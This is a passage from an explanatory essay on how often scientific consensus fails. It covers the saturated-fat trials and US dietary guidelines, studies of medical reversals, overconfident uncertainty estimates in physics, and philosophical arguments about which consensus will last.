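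This 2006 result was strong evidence against the claim that cutting all kinds of fat protects the heart. It was a much weaker test of the claim about saturated fat, because the women had cut that by only about 3 points. Their LDL cholesterol, the kind that builds up in artery walls, fell by about 4 mg/dL. In trials of statins, the main cholesterol-lowering drugs, a fall of 39 mg/dL prevents about 22% of heart attacks and strokes. If diet works the same way, a fall of 4 mg/dL should prevent between 2 and 3%. The researchers found 3% fewer cases of heart disease, with a margin of error from 10% fewer to 6% more, so they could not have distinguished a benefit that small from no benefit.

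The Minnesota Coronary Experiment tested saturated fat more directly. Between 1968 and 1973, Ivan Frantz and Keys controlled the meals of more than 9,000 people in mental hospitals and a nursing home, and gave about half of them corn oil in place of much of their saturated fat. *The Lipid–Heart Hypothesis and the Keys Equation Defined the Dietary Guidelines*, a review critical of Keys, reports that the corn-oil diet halved saturated fat to 9.2% of energy. Cholesterol fell by 5.0 mg/dL in the control group and 31.2 in the corn-oil group, fairly close to the 35 to 40 predicted by Keys's equation. But the corn-oil group had 27.2 heart attacks and sudden deaths per 1,000 person-years, compared with 25.7 in the control group.

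Frantz did not publish these figures until 1989, and he later told a journalist that the result had disappointed him. Ramsden and colleagues (2016), in *Re-evaluation of the traditional diet-heart hypothesis*, analysed data they had recovered from the trial and found no benefit from the corn oil diet. They also found that the people whose cholesterol fell most were the most likely to die. This doesn't establish that lowering cholesterol caused the deaths, because only the diet was assigned at random, and serious illness can itself lower cholesterol. Most patients also left the hospitals within a year, which may be too soon for a diet to affect the heart.

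Ramsden had earlier recovered the data from a Sydney trial of 458 men with recent heart trouble. *Saturated fats, dairy foods and cardiovascular health* gives the death rates as 17.6% among men who switched to safflower oil and margarine and 11.8% among the rest. Fewer than 70 men died in all, and the margarine may have contained harmful trans fats.

In 2020, Cochrane, an international network that pools the results of medical trials, reviewed 15 trials with 56,675 participants in *Effect of cutting down on the saturated fat we eat*. The review included only trials that lasted at least two years, which excluded Minnesota. People who cut saturated fat had 17% fewer cardiovascular events, such as heart attacks and strokes, with a margin of error from 2% to 30%. Their death rate was only 4% lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The benefit was larger in trials where cholesterol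 fell further, as one would expect if saturated fat affects cardiovascular risk through cholesterol.

For people without heart disease, Cochrane estimates that one person avoids a cardiovascular event for every 56 who cut saturated fat for about four years. Given a 17% reduction in risk, that implies that about 10.5% of them would otherwise have had an event, which is a high risk. If their four-year risk were only 2%, about 294 people would have to change their diets for one to benefit.

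### Why the reviews disagree

Critics of the US limit on saturated fat argue in *Dietary Saturated Fats and Health* that even Cochrane's main result is fragile. It stops being statistically significant when the analysis includes only trials in which people actually ate less saturated fat. The Women's Health Initiative, which aimed to reduce total fat, also supplied about 86% of Cochrane's participants.

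*Saturated Fat Restriction for Cardiovascular Disease Prevention* (Yamada, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) left that trial out and included Minnesota. It covered nine trials with 13,532 participants, found no significant effect, and concluded that doctors could not recommend cutting saturated fat to prevent heart disease. But its best estimate was 15% lower odds of a heart attack, with a margin of error from 29% lower to 2% higher. This estimate is closer to Cochrane's than the conclusions suggest, although the two are not strictly comparable because Cochrane's covers a wider range of illnesses.

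The result depends heavily on which of the old trials reviewers count, and each side has a respectable reason for excluding the trials that hurt its case. The consumer group CSPI cites the American Heart Association's 2017 analysis of four "core" trials, in which replacing saturated fat with polyunsaturated fat lowered the risk of heart disease by 29%. One of the four compared two Finnish mental hospitals without randomly assigning the patients, and Yamada and colleagues note that only 246 of 676 male patients stayed for both halves of the study. In another, the Oslo trial, men on the new diet also received sardines canned in cod liver oil, while the control group ate large amounts of hydrogenated fat. The association excluded the Minnesota trial because it was too short and the Sydney trial because of the margarine used in it.

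In *Effect of Interventions Aimed at Reducing or Modifying Saturated Fat Intake*, Steen, Klatt and colleagues (2025) pooled 17 trials with 66,337 participants and separated people by cardiovascular risk. They concluded that people at low risk would gain little or nothing over five years from reducing or modifying their saturated fat intake. People at high risk might gain an important amount, though the certainty of the evidence was low to moderate. People who replaced saturated fat with polyunsaturated fat had 25% fewer non-fatal heart attacks.

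*Revisiting the Evidence Underlying Dietary Recommendations on Saturated Fats and Cardiovascular Disease* (Mansfeldt, Abodi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 32 earlier analyses. Its co-authors include long-standing critics of the official advice and a former president of the American Heart Association. It reports that most of the analyses found no significant link between saturated fat and heart disease, but that replacing saturated fat with polyunsaturated fat seems to help. These findings are compatible because someone who eats less saturated fat has to eat more of something else, and a study that ignores the replacement will average the effects of good and bad replacements.

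The evidence on carbohydrate is less consistent. *Top 10 dietary strategies for atherosclerotic cardiovascular risk reduction* explains that replacing saturated fat with refined carbohydrate may lower LDL cholesterol but can also raise other harmful blood fats, so overall risk does not improve. Mansfeldt and colleagues include an analysis of 344,696 people in which replacing 5% of energy from saturated fat with carbohydrate was associated with a 7% higher risk of heart disease, while replacing it with polyunsaturated fat was associated with a 13% lower risk. But those people had chosen their own diets, and Cochrane found no significant difference between the two replacements in randomised trials.

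### What official advice dropped

American advice changed in stages, and the limit on saturated fat lasted longest.

| Document | Fat of all kinds | Saturated fat | Cholesterol in food |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Dietary Goals*, 1977 | 30% of energy | 10% of energy | 300 mg a day |
| Guidelines, 1980 | "Avoid too much" | "Avoid too much" | "Avoid too much" |
| Guidelines, 2005 | 20–35% | Under 10% | Under 300 mg a day |
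| Guidelines, 2015–2020 | No limit in the main recommendations | Under 10% | No figure |
| Guidelines, 2025–2030 | No limit | No more than 10% | No figure |

The 2015 edition changed less than some headlines implied. An appendix still gave 20 to 35% as the normal range for total fat in adults, and the text still advised people to eat as little cholesterol as possible within a healthy diet. But the expert committee behind that edition had found no appreciable link between the cholesterol people eat and the cholesterol in their blood. The American Heart Association has moved the same way, and its *Top Things to Know* (2026) describes dietary cholesterol as "no longer a primary target" for most people.

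### The 2025–2030 guidelines

PBS reported that members of the Trump administration had promised to end the "war" on saturated fat, but the *Dietary Guidelines for Americans, 2025–2030*, published in January 2026, kept the limit on it. The guidelines say that saturated fat "should not exceed 10% of total daily calories" and that more research is needed on which fats are best. They also recommend three servings of dairy a day, including full-fat dairy, and list butter and beef tallow as options for cooking.

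These recommendations are hard to follow together. For someone eating 2,000 calories a day, the 10% limit is about 22 grams of saturated fat. Three cups of whole milk contain about 14 grams and a tablespoon of butter about 7, which leaves about 1 gram for everything else. Stanford Medicine's *2025–2030 Dietary Guidelines* calls the recommendations on saturated fat inconsistent for this reason.

The government's own evidence report makes the limit still harder to explain. Ramsden, who had led the Minnesota re-analysis, compiled *The Scientific Foundation for the Dietary Guidelines for Americans, 2025–2030*. It concludes that randomised trials do not support going below 10%, which is consistent with a limit at 10%. But it repeats that limit despite also finding no proven benefit from eating less saturated fat than Americans now do, and they average more than 10%.

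An outside committee had reviewed the evidence before Ramsden's team did. The government accepted 14 of its 56 recommendations, accepted 12 in part and rejected 30. The rejected recommendations included replacing butter with vegetable oil and choosing low-fat dairy. Officials objected that the committee had viewed the science through a "health equity lens". Four of the nine scientists who wrote the replacement reviews disclosed funding from beef, pork or dairy organisations. As with the board of 1980, this funding does not show that they misread the trials. The American Society for Nutrition complained that abandoning the established review process undermined confidence in the guidelines.

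The American Heart Association's *New U.S. nutrition guidance emphasizes importance of healthier eating* praises the new guidance's advice on vegetables, whole grains, added sugar and processed food. But the association still recommends low-fat or fat-free dairy and moderation with butter and lard, and it warned that the advice on red meat could lead some people to eat too much saturated fat.

### How much of the old view failed?

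The claim that fat of all kinds causes heart disease has failed. Health authorities adopted it without a trial, the main trial later found no benefit, and the guidelines eventually dropped the limit. It is less clear whether this reversed a scientific consensus. The Food and Nutrition Board's objections in 1980 show that specialists were divided, and Keys's own data had pointed to the type of fat rather than the amount.

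Some of the advice probably did harm. Many people replaced butter with margarine made from partially hydrogenated oil. By 1990, trans fats supplied about 2.6% of the energy in American diets, according to Ramsden's report. In 2002 the National Academies concluded that people should eat as little industrial trans fat as possible.

The claim about saturated fat has survived better. Its defenders argue that saturated fat raises LDL cholesterol and that LDL cholesterol causes heart disease. Feeding experiments support the first step, and the second is supported by statin trials and studies of people who inherit unusually low LDL. Yamada and colleagues object that the drug torcetrapib lowered LDL by about 25% but increased deaths. Torcetrapib also raised blood pressure, so it is a poor guide to what a diet would do. The Minnesota trial is a better objection because the diet itself lowered cholesterol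 and the patients did not benefit.

The most defensible version of the old advice is therefore narrower than "eat less fat". Replacing saturated fat with polyunsaturated fat probably prevents some heart attacks, mainly among people already at high risk, but trials have not shown that it helps people live longer. Researchers may call this a reversal or a refinement, depending on whether they care more about the slogan or the mechanism.

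### Why the advice ran ahead of the evidence

McGovern had a point about waiting, because heart disease was the leading cause of death in the United States and people had to choose what to eat while researchers ran their trials. A good trial would also have needed roughly 49,000 participants who kept to their diets for four years to have an 80% chance of detecting a 17% reduction in a 2% risk. A federal task force advised against a full national diet trial in 1971, largely because of the cost.

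Officials also think about whole populations. If a diet lowers the risk from 2% to 1.66%, hardly anyone will notice a difference, but there will be 3,400 fewer heart attacks and strokes per million people. This is why experts can accept Steen's finding of little benefit for people at low risk and still want everyone to eat less saturated fat, as one scientist told the Science Media Centre. If the advice is mistaken, a small harm to each person also adds up across a country.

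Advice for a whole population has to be simple, and "eat less fat" was easier to remember than a rule about replacing one kind of fat with another. But food companies could follow this advice without making healthier food. According to Ramsden's report, labelling rules from 1993 allowed a fat-free yogurt full of sugar to carry a health claim that plain whole-milk yogurt could not.

Dietary advice becomes harder to test once officials have given it. People who follow it also tend to smoke less, exercise more and see their doctors, so an observational study may link the recommended diet to better health even if the diet does nothing. Ramsden's report raises this problem about studies of vegetable oil that began after the public had been told to eat more of it.

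To prevent a repeat, his report requires strong evidence, ideally from randomised trials, before the government recommends highly processed foods or ingredients over minimally processed ones. The rule requires such evidence for recommending vegetable oil over butter but not for continuing to use butter, although no long trial has shown that cooking with butter protects the heart either.

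## How often does a consensus fail?

Nobody has systematically counted how often scientific consensus fails. To do it properly, someone would have to pick a date, list everything experts in a field agreed on at the time, and check every item decades later. The result would still depend on how they divided the consensus into claims. For example, the old advice on fat could be listed as one claim that failed or as four claims with different outcomes.

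Researchers have instead counted things that are easier to find, such as medical practices that failed in a trial, published conclusions that later experts rejected, and measurements that missed the value accepted today. The failure rates they found range from about 4% to more than 50%, mostly because each is a percentage of something different.

### Established treatments in new trials

The most quoted figure comes from medicine. In *A decade of reversal*, Prasad, Vandross and colleagues (2013) reviewed all 2,044 original articles that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published from 2001 to 2010. Of these, 1,344 concerned a medical practice, and 363 of those tested one that doctors already used. In 146 of the 363 (40.2%), the practice was no better than a lesser treatment. Another 138 (38.0%) reaffirmed the practice, and the other 79 were inconclusive.

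*A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) extended the search to *JAMA* and *The Lancet* and to later years of the first journal. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis*, by several of the same researchers, applied the approach to cancer journals. In each case, the rate depends heavily on whether the denominator is all the studies or only those that tested a practice already in use.

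| Count | Reversals | Share of all studies of a medical practice | Share of studies testing a practice already in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prasad and colleagues: one general journal, 2001–2010 | 146 | 10.9% of 1,344 | 40.2% of 363 |
| Herrera-Perez and colleagues: three general journals, 2003–2017 | 396 | 13.1% of 3,017 | 24.1% of 1,644 |
| *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis*: cancer journals, 2009–2018 | 64 | 4.2% of 1,542 | 12.9% of 495 |

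For treatments that doctors already use, the relevant figures are in the last column, and they still range from 13% to 40%. Some of that spread may come from which trials journals publish, because a trial that overturns a common treatment makes a more striking article than one that confirms it. Herrera-Perez and colleagues acknowledge that editors' choices could have affected their list.

The "reversals" in these counts also include practices that may work. Herrera-Perez and colleagues generally classed a trial as negative if it missed its main goal or failed to show a statistically significant advantage, which can happen even when a treatment works. One of their examples is a trial of yearly mammograms for women from about the age of 40, which enrolled 160,921 women. After almost 11 years, the death rate from breast cancer was 17% lower in the group offered screening, with a margin of error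 from 34% lower to 4% higher. That result is compatible with a useful benefit or with none. The US task force now recommends routine screening for women in their forties, even though the practice was counted as reversed.

"Established" is a loose term too. The team counted a practice as established if guidelines recommended it or there was proof that people used it outside research, even if not widely. One of the 396 reversals concerns wearable fitness trackers. Dieters who wore one lost 3.5 kg over two years, while those who recorded their own progress on a website lost 5.9 kg. But experts had probably never regarded the value of fitness trackers as settled.

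The researchers also looked for systematic reviews, which assess all the trials on a question together. Reviews confirmed 209 of the 396 reversals and were inconclusive about 109, and the team found no review for the other 78. If only the confirmed cases count, the reversal rate for practices already in use drops from 24.1% to 12.7%.

### Why 40% of tested practices is not 40% of medicine

The 40% figure in Prasad's paper describes only practices that researchers had chosen to test, and they have more reason to test a practice when they doubt it. No ethics committee would let doctors withhold insulin from people with type 1 diabetes to test whether it works. When the paper came out, Advisory Board (2013), a health-care research company, mistakenly applied the figure to all current practices, reporting that "About 40% of current medical practices may be ineffective".

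In an interview with Ipaktchian (2012), the physician John Ioannidis, who studies the reliability of medical research, discussed a smaller set of 35 trials, published in 2009, that tested established practices. Slightly under half of the practices failed to provide the claimed benefit. Ioannidis thought doctors had adopted many of these practices long ago on thin evidence or none.

The reported failure rate depends on which practices researchers test. Suppose doctors use 100 practices, of which 20 are doubtful and 80 look solid. If 40% of the doubtful ones and 5% of the solid-looking ones would fail a good trial, that makes 8 doubtful practices and 4 solid-looking ones, or 12 in all. Researchers who test only the doubtful practices will report a failure rate of 40%, although the rate for all 100 is 12%.

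If they also test 20 of the solid-looking practices, they should expect one more failure, for a total of 9 in 40 tests, or 22.5%. The difference between the 40% that Prasad and colleagues found and the 24% in the later count could therefore come from a different mix of practices, even if medicine as a whole was equally reliable in both periods.

The weak point in the example is the 5%. Nobody knows the real figure, because researchers have not tested the practices it describes. If 20% of the solid-looking practices were bad, 24 of the 100 would fail instead of 12. The 8 failures in 20 tests show only that at least 8 of the 100 practices fail.

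A large part of medicine has never been rigorously tested. *Rigour of development of European Society of Cardiology, American College of Cardiology* examined 76 guidelines that the leading American and European heart associations published between 2013 and 2024. Only 14.1% of the recommendations had the highest grade of evidence, while 46.0% rested on expert opinion. Some of the recommendations based on expert opinion must be safe, because the alternative would be absurd. But doctors in the 1980s also had a sensible reason for giving flecainide to heart-attack survivors. No one knows what share of the expert-opinion recommendations trials would support, and these are the ones for which patients depend most on the experts' agreement.

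### Following published findings forward

Another method is to follow published findings over time. Family-medicine researchers took 408 randomised trials from the early 2000s that an information service for doctors had selected for their quality and relevance. They compared each result with a summary of the evidence in 2019. Later research had reversed 35 of the findings, or 9%.

This is consistent with Prasad's 40%. Prasad and colleagues looked at practices that doctors had adopted, often without good evidence, and that researchers later chose to test. The 408 findings came from sound trials, so they are more like the 80 solid-looking practices in the example than the 20 doubtful ones.

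The 9% is probably somewhat too low, because the researchers counted a finding as unreversed even if nobody had studied the question again. It also includes 17 cases, out of 35, in which a treatment that had looked no better than its rival later proved superior. For example, a 2003 trial with 184 children found that the steroid dexamethasone made no important difference to how quickly a sore throat stopped hurting. Six years later, an analysis of eight trials found that steroids brought relief about six hours sooner. The other 18 cases, only 4% of the 408 findings, were favourable results that later research contradicted.

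Some findings are correct when they are made but later stop being true. Doctors used to recommend aspirin to prevent a first heart attack. People's risk of heart disease has since fallen, partly because fewer people smoke, so aspirin now prevents fewer heart attacks but can still cause bleeding. A survey of changed advice would include aspirin, although the change does not show that the earlier trials were wrong.

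*Truth Survival in Clinical Research* (Poynard, Munteanu and colleagues, 2002) covered a much longer period, using 474 conclusions about hepatitis and cirrhosis (scarring of the liver) from articles published between 1945 and 1999. In 2000, a panel of experts judged 60% of them still true, 19% obsolete and 21% false. The researchers put the "half-life of truth" at 45 years. In *Keeping up with medical 'truth'*, Clough (2002) wrote that half of what doctors had learned in medical school would be false or obsolete by the time they retired.

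Clough's "or obsolete" includes conclusions that no one has reversed, such as an accurate one about a drug that nobody prescribes any more. Only the 21% that the panel called false count as reversals here. Liver disease may also be an unusually unstable subject, because virologists did not identify the hepatitis C virus until 1989. For most of the period, researchers could not test patients for one of the main causes of their illness.

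The term "half-life" is also misleading, because it suggests that conclusions fail at a constant rate. If they did, a half-life of 45 years would mean that 73% survived for 20 years and 46% for 50. Actual survival was higher at 20 years, at about 85% for conclusions from randomised trials and 87% for those from other individual studies, but lower at 50 years, averaging 26%. The 50-year figure depends on the oldest articles, because those published after 1950 were less than 50 years old in 2000.

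Poynard and colleagues expected conclusions from better studies to last longer, but found that they didn't. Conclusions from meta-analyses, which combine the results of several studies, had the lowest 20-year survival, at 57% plus or minus 10 points. Among randomised trials, 68% of negative conclusions survived for 50 years, compared with only 14% of positive ones. Part of this gap may exist because a new treatment can make an old one obsolete, but is less likely to change the conclusion that an old one doesn't work.

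None of these counts can pick up a mistake that experts had still not noticed when the researchers checked.

### A failed finding is not a failed consensus

The most discussed failures are those of individual studies. Ioannidis (2005) compared clinical studies cited more than 1,000 times with later research that was larger or better controlled. The later research agreed with 44% of the original results, contradicted 16%, and found a weaker effect than another 16% had reported. Nobody had properly repeated the remaining 24%. Later research therefore contradicted about a fifth of the results that were checked.

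We can't infer that a fifth of medical consensus is false, because a consensus can depend on more than one study. If three studies each have a 20% chance of being wrong and their weaknesses are unrelated, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. But if that 20% is the chance that an instrument used in all three is faulty, the chance that all three are wrong remains 20%, however many times other teams repeat the work with the same instrument.

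Past consensuses have failed even when the findings behind them would probably have replicated, as with the count of 48 human chromosomes and Palmer's failure to find stomach bacteria. Conversely, most findings that fail to replicate don't overturn a consensus, because other scientists had not yet agreed on them. Replication rates are therefore a good guide to how far one should trust a surprising new paper, but a poor one for textbooks.

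### Error bars in physics

Physicists have kept a better record of their mistakes than most scientists, because they publish numbers with margins of error. In *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, Henrion and Fischhoff (1986) compared old estimates of quantities such as the speed of light with later values. If physicists judge their margins correctly, their 98% ranges will miss the true value 2% of the time. Henrion and Fischhoff called the actual share of misses the surprise index.

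The blog Overcoming Bias summarises their results. Of 306 estimates of the properties of particles, 7% missed. In seven smaller sets of estimates, between 7% and 57% missed, with a median of 14%. Physicists were surprised at least three times as often as they should have been. They still did better than people in laboratory experiments on overconfidence, whose 98% ranges typically miss 20% to 40% of the time.

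Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, carried out a much larger check with 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. He did not need to know the true values, because he compared measurements of the same quantity with one another. For each pair he divided the difference by the combined uncertainty:

z = |x₁ − x₂| / √(u₁² + u₂²),

where x₁ and x₂ are the two results and u₁ and u₂ are their standard uncertainties. If one laboratory reports 100 ± 3 and another reports 110 ± 4, the difference is 10 and the combined uncertainty is 5, so z is 2. If scientists judged their uncertainties correctly and errors followed the usual bell curve, z would exceed 2 in 4.6% of pairs and exceed 5 in fewer than one pair in a million.

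| Measurements | Pairs with z above 2 | Pairs with z above 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected from the bell curve | 4.6% | 0.00006% |
| Particle physics | 16% | 2.4% |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 3.3% |
| Medicine | 18% | 2.0% |
| Physical constants | 22% | 7.8% |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 35% | 12% |

Medical researchers estimated the uncertainty in their results about as well as physicists did. The largest disagreements came from exercises in which many laboratories measured the same thing without knowing the expected answer or one another's results. These laboratories varied in quality, which could explain some of the difference. Scientists who know the accepted value may also look harder for errors when their result is far from it, and stop looking once it is close.

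Something like this seems to have happened with the speed of light. Measurements made between 1935 and 1941 agreed well with one another but converged on a value 17 km per second below today's accepted value. *Scientific progress goes zig-zag* (2016) uses Henrion and Fischhoff's plot of these measurements to argue that estimates of physical constants do not move steadily towards the truth.

An error of 17 km per second is about 0.006% of the speed of light. A textbook that gave the speed as roughly 300,000 km per second would have been right throughout. The physics figures are good evidence that scientists overstate their precision, so it makes sense to doubt the last digits of a measurement, but they are not evidence of how often physicists are wrong about what light is.

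No one has measured a failure rate for claims of that kind, in physics or any other basic science. Geologists in 1930 were wrong that continents stay put, but no one has listed everything else they agreed on and checked how much of it held up. The pessimistic induction is the argument that present theories will probably prove false because successful past ones did. Its proponents have to rely on selected examples because no such list exists.

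### Official advice

Guidelines are easier to count because the same organisation often issues several editions. *Recommendation Reversals in Gastroenterology Clinical Practice Guidelines* (Gholami, Khan and colleagues, 2021) examined the specialty that once blamed ulcers on acid. It found 129 topics on which a professional society had published at least two guidelines between 1990 and 2019. The society had reversed a recommendation on 10 of these topics, or about 8%. There were 11 reversals in total, and since one guideline can contain dozens of recommendations, the share of individual recommendations that were reversed must be far smaller.

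Gholami and colleagues used a strict definition, counting a reversal only if a society advised against something it had once recommended and recommended nothing in its place. The 11 cases were not all independent, since an American and a European society each dropped the same drug for alcoholic hepatitis. In another case, the society cited no studies for its original advice or for changing it.

A low count can also mean that committees are slow to admit mistakes. In the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic, committees had almost no studies of possible treatments, so they relied on what doctors knew about similar diseases, according to *Clinical Evidence Informing Treatment Guidelines on Repurposed Drugs for Hospitalized Patients*. In June 2020, the RECOVERY trials in Britain reported that dexamethasone cut deaths by a third among the most severely ill, and found no evidence that the malaria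 drug hydroxychloroquine worked. *Hydroxychloroquine and dexamethasone in COVID-19* reports that the US Food and Drug Administration withdrew its emergency authorisation for hydroxychloroquine that month. But *Analysis of COVID-19 Guideline Quality and Change of Recommendations* found that some guidelines published in September and October still advised against steroids such as dexamethasone.

Anyone counting reversals in the autumn of 2020 would have listed hydroxychloroquine as a failed consensus, although experts had never agreed that it worked, and the outdated advice on steroids as stable.

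Medical guidelines at least come with graded evidence and regular updates. There seems to be no comparable count of reversals for official advice on economics, education or crime. Such a count would be hard to interpret, because governments can change their advice when the evidence has hardly changed, as American bodies did with mammograms.

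## Can we tell in advance which consensus will last?

Nobody has measured how often the large claims of basic science fail, so philosophers have tried to judge in other ways whether today's claims will last. Some argue from the history of science that scientists will eventually abandon even their best current theories. Others look for signs of lasting agreement that an outsider could check without repeating the research.

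### The argument from past failures

Philosophers often trace the pessimistic induction to Larry Laudan's *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981). Laudan was attacking scientific realism, the view that successful theories are at least approximately true. Realists such as Hilary Putnam had argued that the success of science would otherwise be a miracle. The argument against them usually runs as follows:

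1. Many past theories were successful, in that they explained a wide range of facts and made predictions that came true.
2. By present standards, most of those theories were badly wrong, and many described things that do not exist.
3. Success is therefore a poor sign that a theory is even approximately true.
4. Scientists accept present theories because of the same kind of success.
5. Present theories are therefore probably wrong too.

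In his paper, Laudan argues mainly for the first three steps. He lists twelve theories, including the crystalline spheres that medieval astronomers thought carried the planets, and phlogiston, which chemists once thought burning materials gave off. His best example is the aether, which nineteenth-century physicists thought filled space and carried light. Augustin Fresnel's wave theory relied on it and implied that a bright spot should appear in the middle of a round disc's shadow. Experimenters looked for the spot and found it, but physicists no longer believe in the aether. Laudan also cites the geology of 1920 to 1960, which he considers successful even though it assumed that continents stay in place.

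The fifth step does not follow from the third. If success is a poor sign of truth, a successful theory could be either true or false. Concluding that present theories are probably false requires treating past failures as a base rate. Laudan came close to offering a base rate when he guessed that, for every successful theory whose main concepts still seem to describe something real, there were half a dozen whose concepts do not. That would mean only one successful theory in seven had kept its main concepts. But he had not counted, and he chose his examples because they had failed.

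Scientists often accept a theory because it beats every rival they can think of, which is a good method only if the true theory is among the candidates. In his 2006 book *Exceeding Our Grasp*, Kyle Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that the evidence of their day supported equally well, and that later scientists accepted. Darwin, for example, proposed that every part of the body sheds tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and pass to the offspring. According to Stanford, he never considered that parents and children might resemble each other because both develop from the same hereditary material. If scientists have regularly missed such alternatives, today's scientists are probably missing some too.

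In most of the best-known reversals, however, experts dismissed an alternative they could have read about. Wegener had proposed continental drift, and doctors had suspected bacteria, decades before most experts agreed. This pattern may be a selection effect, if reversals with a ridiculed pioneer are more likely to become famous. An alternative that nobody has thought of is harder to guard against, since an outsider can't find it by reading the dissenters.

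### Do past failures predict future ones?

Some realists, including Philip Kitcher and Stathis Psillos, reply that the false parts of old theories did not produce the successes. Fresnel's bright spot follows from the mathematics of waves, which physicists still use, and the calculation works whatever the waves travel through. On this view, a successful prediction is evidence only for the parts of the theory needed to make it.

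It is hard to know which parts those are before the theory fails. Laudan points out that the physicist James Clerk Maxwell considered the aether better confirmed than any other theoretical entity in natural philosophy. Maxwell understood the theory as well as anyone at the time, and he would probably have named the aether as a part to keep. *Second level evidence for future-proof science*, a paper sympathetic to realism, accepts that only later failure shows that a hypothesis was inessential. So we can be confident that some of our beliefs are entirely true and still not know which ones.

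Ludwig Fahrbach objects that most science is too recent for old failures to be a fair sample. Fahrbach (2009), in *How the Growth of Science Ended Theory Change*, estimates that scientists have done at least 80% of all scientific work since 1950, and claims that practically all the most successful theories have been stable since then. If the amount of work done each year doubles every T years, the share of all work done in the last t years is

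1 − 2^(−t/T).

If the amount of scientific work doubles every 25 years, about 80% of all the work done by 2009 was done after 1950 (1 − 2^(−2.36)). Nearly all of Laudan's twelve theories had failed before 1950, so they come from the first 20% or so.

The same formula also shows a weakness in the reply. If work doubles every 25 years, half of all scientific work is less than 25 years old, and theories that depend on it have had little time to fail. Errors can last longer than that, as when biologists took 33 years to correct their count of human chromosomes. The amount of research is also a poor measure of how severely researchers have tested a theory. Between 1950 and 1980, for example, doctors published a great deal on stomach acid without checking whether bacteria mattered.

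Fahrbach defends only the most successful theories. His examples in *Pessimistic Meta-Induction and the Exponential Growth of Science* include the atomic theory of matter, evolution, and the role of viruses and bacteria in infectious disease. Geologists gave up the view that continents are fixed after 1950, so he has to say that it was never among the most successful theories. That may well be right, but his defense is useful only if someone could have recognized this in 1950.

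Another philosopher, Moti Mizrahi, objects that the list of failures is not a random sample. Theories chosen because they failed can show that successful theories sometimes fail, but not how often. When Mizrahi tested the historical record more systematically, he did not find the pattern one would expect if the history of science were a graveyard of theories. His demand for a random sample is fair but hard to meet, because it requires a complete list of theories to draw from, and any existing reference book favours those that lasted or failed memorably.

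Given the replies, step 5 is a weak forecast, and narrow claims seem safer than the theories around them. *Identifying Future-Proof Science*, an abstract by the philosopher Peter Vickers, gives the example that oxygen atoms are heavier than hydrogen atoms. This would still be true even if physicists changed their whole account of what an atom is. Vickers adds that most opponents of realism would agree, some because they see no plausible alternative that scientists could have overlooked.

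### Proposed marks of a lasting consensus

Vickers, who led the COVID-19 survey described earlier, wants a test for what he calls future-proof science. Mößner (2023), in *Science evaluation and future-proof science*, defines this as results that will remain part of scientific knowledge as long as humans exist. Hardly anyone can examine all the evidence for a scientific claim, so Vickers recommends examining the scientists instead. In *What is future-proof science?*, Vickers (2022) counts a claim as future-proof if the relevant scientific community is large, international and diverse, and at least 95% of its members would call the claim a scientific fact. He says no claim meeting these conditions has ever been overturned. On OUPblog he adds that the agreement must be "born of scientific labour", which rules out assumptions that everyone shares but nobody has investigated.

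Vickers's most interesting evidence comes from cases where scientists agreed on something before they could observe it. Chemists agreed that the benzene molecule is a hexagonal ring, and microscopes later showed the ring. Geologists agreed that continents move, and instruments later measured the movement. Vickers writes in The Conversation that later observation has vindicated the consensus in every case where it was truly solid. These cases are good tests because the instruments could have shown the scientists were wrong.

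The old count of 48 human chromosomes seems to be a counterexample. If someone had polled the relevant biologists in 1950, more than 95% might well have called it a fact. Vickers could answer that the community was too small or too uniform, but he would need to show this without relying on knowledge of the right number.

Vickers builds on Naomi Oreskes's *Why Trust Science?* (2019), which bases trust in science on how scientists examine one another's work. In her account, people with different backgrounds notice different mistakes, so a claim deserves trust when it has survived open criticism from a diverse community. She does not promise that such a claim will last. He quotes her as writing that "scientific truths are perishable", and objects that this would mean we do not really know that smoking causes cancer. But a person deciding whether to smoke needs a claim that is reliable today,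 and Oreskes thinks science can supply one.

Boaz Miller's *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013) starts from the fact that people can agree for reasons that have little to do with the truth. In 1956, leading geneticists signed a report on radiation for the US National Academy of Sciences that hid major disagreements about safe doses. They feared that physicists would claim the subject and thought the public could not cope with uncertainty. Someone applying Vickers's test to public statements could easily have taken that report as evidence of a real consensus.

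For Miller, we should trust a consensus when shared knowledge is the best explanation for it. He sets three conditions, each of which a community can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- The members use the same standards of evidence and mean the same thing by their key terms. In 1994 a United Nations conference in Cairo agreed on a document about population, but countries could interpret terms such as "women's empowerment" in different ways, so there may have been little real agreement behind it.
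- Several different kinds of evidence appear to point the same way, and nobody is suppressing evidence that doesn't.
- The members are socially diverse. Miller imagines that many kinds of study agree that second-hand smoke is harmless, and that tobacco companies turn out to have funded them all. The studies would look as varied as before, but one would no longer trust them.

Aviezer Tucker argued that a large and varied group is unlikely to agree by accident, because many different biases would all have to favor the same conclusion. Miller replies that this is true only of complete agreement, which is rare. Suppose each of 100 people independently has a 95% chance of accepting a claim, for whatever reason. The chance that all 100 accept it is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, but the chance that more than 90 do is about 97%. Separate biases can therefore produce a large majority.

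Miller thinks this happened with ulcers. He blames Palmer's prestige, the belief that bacteria could not live in stomach acid, and drug companies' lack of interest in a one-off cure. Radomski and his co-authors showed that researchers had largely given up on bacteria as a cause before Palmer's paper, so Palmer probably mattered less than Miller supposes. But doctors did have several separate reasons for preferring the acid theory.

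### Would the marks have warned anyone?

The table applies the three tests to the claims in the five cases, at a date when each claim had wide support. "Warning" means the claim would have failed the test.

| Claim and date | Vickers | Miller | Oreskes |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Feeblemindedness" is mainly hereditary (1920) | Warning: near-total agreement among geneticists, but a narrow community | Warning: experts relied on one another, and on Goddard's pedigrees | Warning: the people being judged had no voice |
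| Homosexuality is a disorder (1965) | Warning: one school of thought dominated | Warning: the evidence came from patients | Warning: gay psychiatrists could not speak openly |
| Continents do not move (1930) | Warning: opinion differed by country | Warning: some rocks and fossils pointed the other way | Partial warning: critics published, but few Americans followed them up |
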